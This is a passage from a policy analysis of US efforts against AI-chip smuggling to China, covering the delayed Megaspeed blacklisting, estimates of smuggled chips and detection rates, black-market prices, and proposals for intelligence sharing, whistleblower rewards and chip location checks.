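Ministers from the two countries discussed the case in Washington on 12 and 13 November and agreed to keep talking, but did not disclose what they would share. Later that month Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised to continue Singapore's investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The investigation covers Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in Singapore since it began. Between February 2025 and July 2026 Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences, including fraud in server purchases, that carry prison terms of up to 20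 years. So Singapore was willing to prosecute when it had the evidence, and its difficulty with Megaspeed was getting records from abroad.

### The dispute over the listing

BIS filed the notice adding Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after its agents visited the company. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the Office of the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen".

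Bessent's account is puzzling under the committee's rules. The Trade Representative has no vote on listings, but the other three departments Bessent named can vote: State, Defense and, where appropriate, the Treasury. If all five possible voters took part, those three would have a majority and could outvote Commerce. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have needed the Energy Department, which Bessent did not mention, and a tie would have sent the dispute to a higher committee.

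Commerce could still have delayed the listing, because it chairs the committee, circulates the proposals that start the 30-day clock and publishes the entries. That would fit Bessent's remark about the pen. Alternatively, the other departments may have told Commerce what they wanted but never submitted a formal proposal. Bessent did not say whether one existed, and he referred questions about the process to Commerce.

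Press accounts based on unnamed sources go further. According to Rogelberg, Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spent months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable, and that Bessent confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room. Bessent would not discuss that conversation. The *New York Times* reported that Lutnick had argued to senior White House officials that export restrictions would worsen the trade war with China.

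Commerce did not immediately respond to questions from Axios or Fortune. Its defence is in the joint statement, which the two departments issued partly to correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting". They say that Commerce opened the investigation, requested Nvidia's records and sent its agents to Megaspeed, and they praise its "excellent work". That is a fair answer to the claim that Commerce ignored the company, but the statement does not explain the missing listing or mention any request from prosecutors to wait. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

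Many other companies' listings were also delayed. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 firms it considered security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. A criminal investigation of Megaspeed can't explain those other delays, but trade diplomacy could explain many of them. Trade diplomacy does not explain the first few months of Megaspeed's delay, however, because BIS was still adding companies to the list until the autumn of 2025.

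Bessent had an interest in blaming Commerce because he had led the trade talks with China that critics hold responsible for the freeze on new listings. His department can also impose financial sanctions, although these need a separate legal basis and would have been much harsher on Megaspeed than a licence requirement.

The eventual listing covered seven companies. Bot Mutiny names three in Malaysia, including Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, three in Singapore and one in Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to name the subsidiaries individually because it had extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule two weeks earlier. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and has promised to use every legal means to protect its reputation.

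### Whether a prosecution is a reason to wait

Commerce has not publicly cited the criminal inquiry as its reason for not listing the company, but it is the most defensible reason available. A listing tells the public that the government distrusts a company, and suspects who read it may wipe their phones, warn their partners or move abroad. In Gatekeeper, a single detained shipment led the ring to change its route.

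Waiting can also produce evidence. If BIS had listed Megaspeed in July 2025, Liaw might not have asked Shao for 256 more servers or sent him a newspaper article three months later. Both messages are now in the indictment. The public record does not show when investigators obtained them, so outsiders cannot tell whether agents were watching the scheme or found the messages on a phone afterwards. A deliberate delay could have been meant to collect the messages only if agents were already watching.

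A prosecutor may also worry about having to disclose the listing proposal, in which officials must write down what they believe about the company and why. Prosecutors may have to disclose it if it differs from the account given at trial or contains evidence that helps the defendant. The problem is worse when the proposal relies on secret reports. But American law generally lets the government take civil and criminal action over the same conduct at the same time, so drafting the proposal carefully would usually be better than delaying it for long.

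The first argument against waiting is that Megaspeed was still importing GB300s into Malaysia in November 2025, long after Nvidia had stopped supplying it. A "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it, whereas an Entity List entry would have made it illegal for any supplier in the world to send Megaspeed those chips without a licence. Nobody has proved that the chips went to China, but letting through $787 million worth of equipment in one month is a large risk to take for a prosecution that might fail.

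A listing is also meant to come before proof. By the end of June 2025, BIS knew about suspicious activity, Nvidia's decision to stop sales and whatever its own agents had learned at Megaspeed. If BIS always waited for the criminal case to finish, it would in effect apply the standard for a conviction to a decision for which Congress set a much lower one. Investigations also have no deadline, and a well-advised company could prolong one for years.

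Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List could even have helped the prosecutors. Liaw can now argue that he hid the buyer's name only to get around his employer's hold. If Megaspeed had been listed when he allegedly arranged those orders, hiding its name would have looked much more like deliberate evasion of American law.

How much these arguments weigh depends on what the suspects already knew:

| Period | What the suspects knew | What a listing might have cost the criminal case |
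|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 24 June 2025 | Megaspeed may have known only that suppliers were wary | It could have exposed the investigation before agents had questioned anyone |
| 24 June 2025 to March 2026 | Megaspeed knew that two governments were investigating; Liaw may not have known that he was a suspect | It could have alarmed Liaw and the people around him |
| March to November 2026 | Liaw, Chang and Sun faced public charges; Shao did not | Probably little, unless agents hoped to arrest Shao outside China |

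The case for secrecy was therefore strongest before the visit to Megaspeed and weakest after the March indictment. A listing between March and November 2026 would probably have revealed little. Megaspeed had lost its main supplier, its chief executive had surrendered her passport and later left Singapore, and newspapers had been writing about the company for months. BIS also published the listing 15 days before prosecutors unsealed the charges against Shao, while the inquiry into Megaspeed was still open, so by then the listing evidently did not have to wait for the inquiry to end.

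In the meantime, BIS could send "is informed" letters to Megaspeed's other suppliers without a public announcement. Public accounts do not show whether it did. Such letters might have stopped some of the later deliveries, but they can also alert a suspect who works for the supplier. Liaw, for example, could have seen a letter sent to Super Micro in 2025.

A sensible compromise would have prosecutors request a delay in writing, tie it to a step such as an arrest or a search, and let it lapse after a few months unless they renew it. The Justice Department has no vote on the committee, so it can now make such a request only informally. A written request would also settle arguments like this one, because Congress could ask to see it.

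## How much the monitoring catches

Holding off on a blacklisting to protect a prosecution is easier to defend if prosecutions reach most smugglers. Outsiders can compare the number of chips in the criminal charges with estimates of how many reached China, but the estimates are so uncertain that the charges could cover anywhere from a few percent to 40% of those chips.

### The official totals

In their joint statement of 17 November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the current administration. The charges concern alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The departments did not name the cases or say how many chips were involved. The six are probably Gatekeeper, the Florida case, ALX, Greg Lui, Super Micro and the case against Zheng, Kelly and English. Together, these cases had 16 individual defendants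 and one company, Hao Global, by then. Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have pleaded guilty, and a court has probably sentenced one of the ALX defendants. The other charges are unproved.

The departments also cited an eighteen-fold rise in export penalties compared with the Biden administration, but this is weak evidence about enforcement on AI chips. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026. Almost all of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, neither of which was selling AI chips.

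### Estimates of the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. It modelled two routes, one in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers and another in which real cloud companies act as fronts and order directly from server makers. A simulation repeatedly drew values from plausible ranges for the number of sellers and the size of their orders, based mostly on press reports. The median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, but the total could have been from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

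The main assumption is that the smugglers who talk to journalists are representative of the rest. A rough check, based on a search of three Chinese websites, found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Some of the listings are probably fake.

Such estimates can change quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. CNAS put the odds of more than 12,500 arriving in 2024 at 50% if smugglers made a concerted effort. Its later median estimate for 2024 was 11 times that number.

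Most later estimates measure computing power in "H100-equivalents" instead of counting chips. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an A100 as about a third of one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the CNAS figure for 2024, treated each chip as one H100, and added a simulated figure for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Super Micro indictment had raised the 2025 figure by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

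Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods of estimating how many chips were smuggled to China. The diversion method starts with allegations from indictments and the press covering about 157,000 chips, discounts them for the chance that the allegations are false or the chips didn't end up in China, and scales up the result to allow for undetected smuggling. The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each might sell in a year. The diversion method gave 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method 700,000, with a blended median of 660,000.

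| Estimate | Period | Low | Middle | High | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 17,500 chips | 140,000 chips | 780,000 chips | Smugglers in press reports are typical |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 193,500 H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 1.35 million | CNAS is right about 2024, and reported cases are a guide to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 290,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 1.6 million | About a quarter of diversion comes to light |
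| Epoch AI, counted in chips | 2024–25 | 211,000 chips | 466,000 chips | 1.09 million chips | The same |

The low and high figures are the bounds of 90% ranges, and the bounds for Grunewald and Fist are as ChinaTalk reports them. The three medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk reused the CNAS number, Epoch AI reused CNAS's assumptions about sellers, and all three estimates depend on much of the same journalism.

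### From charges to a detection rate

The charges mostly give dollar values, so the comparison requires a price per chip. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, the $300 million in his case would buy about 8,600 chips, and the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 71,000.

It is less clear how many of the Super Micro chips reached China. According to Epoch AI, the March indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there, or about 14,600 chips, but also alleges that "most" of the servers went on to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives a reason to believe that most did. The servers reportedly went to a Bangkok company and would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only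 a few hundred.

| Case | Basis for the count | Chips allegedly sent to China |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Indictment, converted at $35,000 per chip | 14,600 to 71,400 |
| Greg Lui | Indictment, converted at $35,000 per chip | 8,600 |
| Gatekeeper | Plea agreement, as reported by Epoch AI | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | Epoch AI's estimate | 1,600 |
| Florida case | Indictment | 400 |
| Total | | about 27,000 to 84,000 |

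The table leaves out chips that agents stopped and the $170 million order by Zheng, Kelly and English, which never went through, because the outside estimates cover only chips that arrived. A count of all chips in charged cases would include both.

Epoch AI's chip count fits the period best, since nearly all the alleged shipments took place in 2024 and 2025. Some of Lui's were in 2023, which raises the rate slightly.

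| Chips in the charges | Share of the low estimate (211,000) | Share of the middle estimate (466,000) | Share of the high estimate (1.09 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| 84,000 | 40% | 18% | 8% |

If most of the Super Micro servers did reach China, the best guess is therefore between 10% and 20%. Assuming a price of $45,000 per chip, which Malaysian import records imply for the newer GB300, lowers the 18% estimate to 15%. Counting computing power instead of chips raises it to about 23%, because many of the Super Micro servers held B200s.

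Removing the Super Micro case makes a far bigger difference. The remaining charges cover about 12,400 chips, less than 3% of the middle estimate. Because the rate depends so much on one investigation, it is a poor guide to how well the system usually works.

The comparison is almost useless for 2024 alone, because public accounts do not divide the Super Micro sales by year and the CNAS range is so wide. The other cases account for at most about 11,000 chips that year, which is 8% of the CNAS median and between 1% and 63% across its range.

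Dividing the known cases by Epoch AI's total is also partly circular, because that total depends on an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI gave the rate a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resale method avoids this circularity, but it depends on guesses about how many sellers there are and how much they sell.

Seizures are much smaller. In Gatekeeper, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if all of that were chips, it would come to roughly 2,200 at the price of about $23,000 each that Hao Global paid in its second order. Together with the 50 H200s from Florida, that is about half of one percent of the middle estimate. Investigators have mostly identified shipments after the chips had gone.

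None of these percentages measures BIS's monitoring alone. A tip from a seller or a warehouse worker may have started a case, and BIS may know about many shipments that have not led to charges.

### Smugglers outside American reach

BIS can more easily stop or penalise a company that has a presence in the United States, as Grunewald and Fist point out. Sellers based there leave records that agents can seize, as did the ten defendants in Gatekeeper, the Florida case, ALX and the Lui case. Some are also careless. According to Gerut, Zheng allegedly assured his partner over WeChat that "no one can hold it as evidence against us", in messages that are now in the court file.

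A smuggling ring based entirely in Asia leaves much less for American agents to find. Grunewald and Fist describe one such case, reported by the technology news site *The Information*. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the chips went to China. The deal may have involved no American export declaration and no American office that agents could search.

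Such smuggling was not rare. Allen's written testimony to the House science committee describes eight separate smuggling networks whose members *The Information* interviewed in mid-2024, a year before the ALX arrests. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, for a total of at least $800 million.

Customs statistics point the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $35,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 91,000 chips, slightly more than the total in the American charges. Some of these chips could also be counted in the charges, since several of the charged rings used Malaysia. Part of the gap may also come from how countries record trade. They often record imports by where goods were made and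 exports by their next destination, so a server that travels through Hong Kong can appear in one country's figures but not the other's.

Searching for named chips in open records finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. C4ADS says these totals almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

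Other governments catch some of what the United States misses, including two cases that are not in the American totals. Singapore's fraud case involves $390 million worth of servers. In Malaysia, customs stopped 72 servers worth $13 million that were bound for another Asian country through Kuala Lumpur airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

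An average of 18% could therefore hide a large difference between smuggling rings that have an American seller and those that don't. Suppose half the smuggled chips pass through rings with an American seller. If investigators expose 30% of those chips and 6% of the rest, the overall rate is 18%, but a smuggler who avoids American sellers faces only a fifth of the risk.

### Why prosecutions have increased

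The Justice Department announced all six of these cases in August 2025 or later. One possible reason for the increase is that there was more smuggling to find. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and that their computing power tripled.

Another explanation is that the government made chip cases a priority. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that anything connected to China was now the top priority in export enforcement, and that most investigations take years. If he is right about the timing, many of the 2026 charges come from investigations that began before the current administration took office. Lui's alleged shipments, for example, date from 2023 and 2024.

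Detection may also have improved, but a count of defendants alone mostly reflects how active prosecutors have been. To show that detection has improved, BIS would have to publish how many investigations it opens each year, how long after a shipment it learns of the problem, and how many leads come from its own analysts.

### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia says large-scale smuggling is impractical. A spokesperson told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because big systems need service and support, which the company does not provide for smuggled machines. Nvidia has also called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

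Smuggled chips may be less useful without Nvidia's support. ChinaTalk, which thinks smuggling is extensive, says it is unclear how much of the smuggled hardware can run in large clusters without Nvidia's engineers. But a buyer can run a trained model for customers without linking tens of thousands of chips, and independent repairers in China already service smuggled servers.

The evidence that chips are diverted on a commercial scale is much stronger than it was in 2024, and the guilty pleas are only part of the reason. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents. An Israeli security firm detected 32 banned B300s on China Telecom's network but could not establish their physical location. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting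 worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have also found gaps in Nvidia's own checks on customers.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power equals about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. "A drop in the bucket" may be a fair description relative to Nvidia's worldwide output, but the controls exist to limit China's share.

Nvidia may still be right about Megaspeed. When it audited the company in late 2025, it failed to find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published a count. Those 50,000 chips, mostly powerful Blackwell models, make up almost 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China. The detection rate above excludes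 them because prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

### What black-market prices suggest about deterrence

Enforcement can also deter smuggling, which no count of cases would measure. Deterrence might be visible in prices, because smugglers should charge more if smuggling becomes riskier.

In 2024 there was little sign that monitoring was restricting the supply of smuggled chips. They did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks, according to Grunewald and Fist, although Epoch AI puts the usual markup higher, at 50% to 100%. In July 2025 a Chinese distributor still compared the trade to a seafood market with "no shortage", according to *Financial Times* reporting reproduced in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

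Prices then rose sharply. Traders told the *Financial Times* that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled from 4 million yuan (about $570,000) in the six months to June 2026, according to *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), on the Taiwanese site TechNews 科技新報. By late November, sellers in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market were asking five to seven times the American price for high-end Nvidia chips. A similar server had cost $2 million two months earlier, according to *在深圳華強北市場 報價比美國高五倍* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily 星島日報.

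The rise in chip prices in Shenzhen is the best available evidence that enforcement has made smuggling harder. Unlike the case totals, these prices also reflect what happens to smuggling rings with no American members. But they are asking prices from a few traders, and Chinese demand for computing power was growing at the same time. Beijing's limits on legal H200 imports probably pushed prices up as well.

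High prices also reward the smugglers who remain. If a server sells for *m* times what it cost, a smuggler covers the cost of the hardware as long as less than 1 − 1/*m* of shipments are lost. That limit is a third of shipments at 1.5 times the cost and four-fifths at five times. Freight, bribes and middlemen lower the limit, but known seizures are still far below it. Any deterrent effect probably comes from the risk of prison, which is small for someone who never leaves China.

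### Renting instead of smuggling

Some companies that give up on smuggling chips get computing power abroad instead. According to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs by flying suitcases*, people in the industry told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that American pressure had made smuggling harder, and that Chinese companies were taking their data to Southeast Asia and the Middle East to use chips there.

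Until November 2026 such rentals were generally legal, so no smuggling estimate includes them. They may give Chinese companies access to more chips than smuggling does. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies remotely use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its figure for smuggled chips, though it considers this the least certain number in its study. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

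The November rule now requires licences for much of this business, which could send some of the demand back to smugglers. Thousands of B300s reportedly went up for sale after the rule came out, and the trader GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). If the sellers are foreign data centres that have lost their Chinese customers, BIS will have to find out where those chips go next.

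## Proposals to expand intelligence support

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the Commerce Department to lead a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce the chip controls worldwide. They would identify countries that smugglers could use to divert chips. BIS could then inspect more buyers there, especially where it has no resident Export Control Officer. The plan also recommends exploring chip features that verify location.

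The plan is a statement of policy, so it gives Commerce no money or legal powers. The agencies can share intelligence without new powers, but someone has to lend staff and provide secure rooms. Two months later, Chung pointed out that the plan lacked details on how to carry out the partnership.

BIS has acted on other parts of the plan. In its regulatory agenda for 2026, BIS promised to put the export-control recommendations into effect by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier, and the remote-access rule came out in November. BIS has also posted more officials abroad. But the administration does not appear to have announced a joint unit with the intelligence agencies or named anyone to run one.

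### Lending analysts to BIS

Chung would start with about ten detailees, officials lent by one agency to another. They would come from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Treasury's intelligence office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The group would include analysts, technical specialists and targeting officers (who choose the people and companies an agency should watch).

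Suppose a Thai company applies for a licence to buy 500 servers. An intercepted message links its director to a company on the Entity List, but the licensing officer has never seen it. A detailee from an intelligence agency could search that agency's files before the officer decides, and ask the agency to collect more if the files held nothing. If the same director was behind another company's application six months later, the detailee might recognise the name.

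Chung argues that this requires only agreements between agencies, with no new law or budget. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, could lend secure rooms and computers until BIS has enough of its own. He is probably right that no new law is needed but too optimistic about the budget. An agency that borrows staff normally has to repay the lender, unless the work also serves the lender's purposes. BIS's enforcement arm costs about $408,000 per position, so ten detailees at that rate would cost roughly $4 million a year, or 3% of its 2026 budget.

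Analysts are harder to find than funding. Chung notes that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center has to compete for scarce technical experts within its own agency. He would take the ten detailees from teams that already work on computing and smuggling, which would move them closer to the officials who can block a sale but would not give the government any more analysts. That would help if BIS is missing reports that already exist, but it could worsen the shortage of reports if the agencies are writing too few. A one-year trial could show which problem is larger by counting how often a detailee's search changed a licensing decision.

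Chung proposes three safeguards to reassure companies that fear spies will read their files. The people who direct intelligence collection would not see company reports, BIS would use separate staff to deal with industry, and inspectors general could check for misuse.

Complete separation would defeat much of the purpose, because analysts find smugglers by comparing sellers' records with other information. It might be better for detailees to give BIS staff a name or serial number to look up. BIS would log each request and return only the matching records, so the detailees would never browse Nvidia's customer files.

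Companies already have to worry about Congress publishing their information, and an inspector general cannot protect them from that. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about the enforcement of the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026). The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee relied on the Export Control Reform Act to publish details of Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications in November.

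### A permanent chip cell

Chung also proposes a permanent cell for AI chips inside the Export Enforcement Coordination Center (E2C2), which now mainly keeps agencies' cases from interfering with one another. The cell would have teams to pick targets, a unit to vet buyers, and analysts who work with industry and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

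A president could widen E2C2's duties by executive order. The running costs would depend on how many people the agencies assign, and Chung gives no figure for the cell.

E2C2's location is a drawback because it is in the Department of Homeland Security, while the licensing officials are in Commerce. If the detailees were split between BIS and E2C2, each group might have half of what it needed. With only ten people, it would make more sense to put them all in BIS, where they could stop a sale before the chips leave.

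The detailees could also help BIS test its rules. Chung suggests "red-teaming", in which officials use what they know about Chinese buyers to work out how those buyers would evade a control. For example, a red team could have tried to pass off a shell company as American-owned before BIS exempted American-owned companies from the November licence requirement.

### Giving chip smuggling a higher priority

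Detailees can search only what their agencies have collected, so Chung also wants the White House to add export enforcement to the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. This would require no new law, but satellites and linguists assigned to chip smuggling would be unavailable for other work.

Congress can also direct the agencies through the annual Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets limits on their spending and often orders them to study or report on particular subjects. Much of the detail on money and staff is in a classified schedule, so lawmakers could increase support for BIS without the public knowing. The act for fiscal 2027 is part of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill as of the 8 December text.

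Congress could also use an authorisation act to create an intelligence office in the Commerce Department, as it did for the Treasury in the act for fiscal 2004. Such an office would cost far more than ten detailees and take years to staff, but it would give Commerce a regular say in what the intelligence agencies collect, which detailees could not do.

Chung thinks unclear guidance makes intelligence agencies too cautious about the ban on stealing secrets for American companies. The rules do allow intelligence agencies to support export control enforcement. Under a 2014 presidential directive on signals intelligence, since largely replaced, identifying trade or sanctions violations did not count as seeking a competitive advantage. A 2022 executive order on the same subject permits agencies to collect foreign commercial information to protect national security. A 1996 law also lets intelligence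 agencies collect information abroad about foreigners when an American law-enforcement agency asks.

Tracing the owner of a shell company therefore looks lawful. The legal question is harder when an agency reads a Chinese chip designer's emails to find its suppliers and also sees the company's prices and designs. The agency could give BIS the suppliers' names but could not give Nvidia the prices to help it compete. Written guidance with examples like this would save analysts from asking a lawyer about every report.

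### Warning the sellers

Chung also wants the agencies to declassify some of what they know and share it with companies. The agencies could describe the kinds of names that shell companies use, the places where chips disappear and the ordering patterns of known smugglers. He cites the American disclosures about Russia's military build-up before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which helped Ukraine prepare. The President and the agencies already have the power to declassify information, so the main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk of exposing a source.

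BIS can already send a seller a "red flag" letter about a particular customer, as its 2024 guidance describes. There is a dispute over how much additional warnings would have helped Nvidia. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that Nvidia had not known its chips were being diverted, and that a Republican senator demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the company had been told. More warnings might have changed little if those letters named suspicious customers, but Chung has a stronger case if they were vague.

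Smugglers can read public warnings too, so if BIS announces that shell companies tend to have similar names, smugglers will name the next one differently. General advice about power supplies or ownership is safer to publish, because smugglers would have to spend money to pass those tests. Suspects' names are better sent in confidential letters to every likely supplier, since a letter to Nvidia alone would revive the concern about intelligence agencies favouring one company.

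### Sharing with other governments

The United States shares intelligence most closely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Chung proposes adding a standing arrangement on AI with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which make advanced chips or the equipment for producing them. He points to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western countries quietly coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc. Officials could set up a similar exchange without a treaty.

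These countries can help keep China from building its own chip industry. Smuggled servers more often disappear in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore, which are not on Chung's list. Sharing intelligence with their governments is riskier, because a local official might warn a data centre's owner. BIS could limit the risk by sharing only a container's number and arrival date, which would be enough for customs officers to find and open it.

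Other governments may resent American monitoring. Chung wants continuous checks on the large computing centres that governments are building in the Gulf, where officials may not want American inspectors around their national systems. He favours tools that confirm where chips are without revealing what users do with them. BIS could also make monitoring a condition of the licence, so that the buyer agrees to it before paying, and share the results with the host government. A government that still refused could buy Chinese chips, but they would be weaker.

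Posting more Export Control Officers would be a simpler way to get information from these countries. BIS has the legal authority to post them but needs approval from the embassy and the host government. Its 2027 budget request, which Congress has not settled, includes 15 extra officials. If each carried out 135 checks a year, BIS would gain about 2,000 checks a year and more than double its total.

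### Rewards for whistleblowers

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025 to pay people who report export violations. Whistleblowers whose information led to fines could receive 10% to 30% of the money. The bill would also protect employees from retaliation. Fines would fund the programme, so it should need little regular funding. The bill is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to add to the defence bill.

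The main attraction of paying insiders for information is that, unlike most secret sources, they can testify in court about a smuggler's intent, but the defence will point out that they stand to be paid.

The size of the reward depends on whether the violator can pay. An informant in a case like Applied Materials', in which the company agreed to pay about $252 million, could receive between $25 million and $76 million. A worker who exposed Hao Global, the Texas shell company with virtually no assets, might receive almost nothing if the reward came only from fines. Lawmakers could address this by basing rewards partly on the value of seized chips or by setting a minimum payment. Otherwise the programme may attract employees of large manufacturers more than the warehouse workers who see smuggled chips being repacked.

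### Checking a chip's location

Rewards and inspections depend on someone seeing the chips, but an electronic check can test the location of many chips without a visit. For example, a server in Singapore could send a random number to a chip that is supposed to be just across the border in Johor. The chip would sign the number with a secret key stored inside it and send it back, and the server would time the reply.

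A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 500 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

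A fast reply is good evidence that the chip has not gone to China, unless someone has copied its key into another device. Slow replies are harder to interpret, since network congestion also causes delays. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, or its owner may have switched it off. If BIS tested a million chips every day and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, it would get 1,000 false alarms a day. Analysts would have to look for groups of chips from the same order that stopped replying at the same time.

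An electronic check could have helped expose the scheme that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Inspectors might mistake a non-working replica for a server, but the replica could not produce the right signature. The check would do nothing, however, about a Chinese company that rents genuine chips in Johor.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking but let the Commerce Department choose the method. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Commerce could choose electronic checks, but the definition also includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, rightly objects that owners can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at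 very short notice. If Commerce chose scheduled audits, the act would mostly repeat the weaknesses of existing end-use checks.

The industry has questioned whether the electronic version would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Chipmakers would probably pay for most of the technical work, and BIS would have to pay people to investigate the alarms.

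Foreign buyers may fear that a chip able to report its location could also spy on them. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to put three chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A location check needs only a signature and a time, so Nvidia could publish the software and let outsiders confirm that it sends nothing else.

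The bill's prospects improved on 3 December, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill. The other two bills would temporarily ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 it dropped a different chip measure after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against it.

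### The Senate licensing bill

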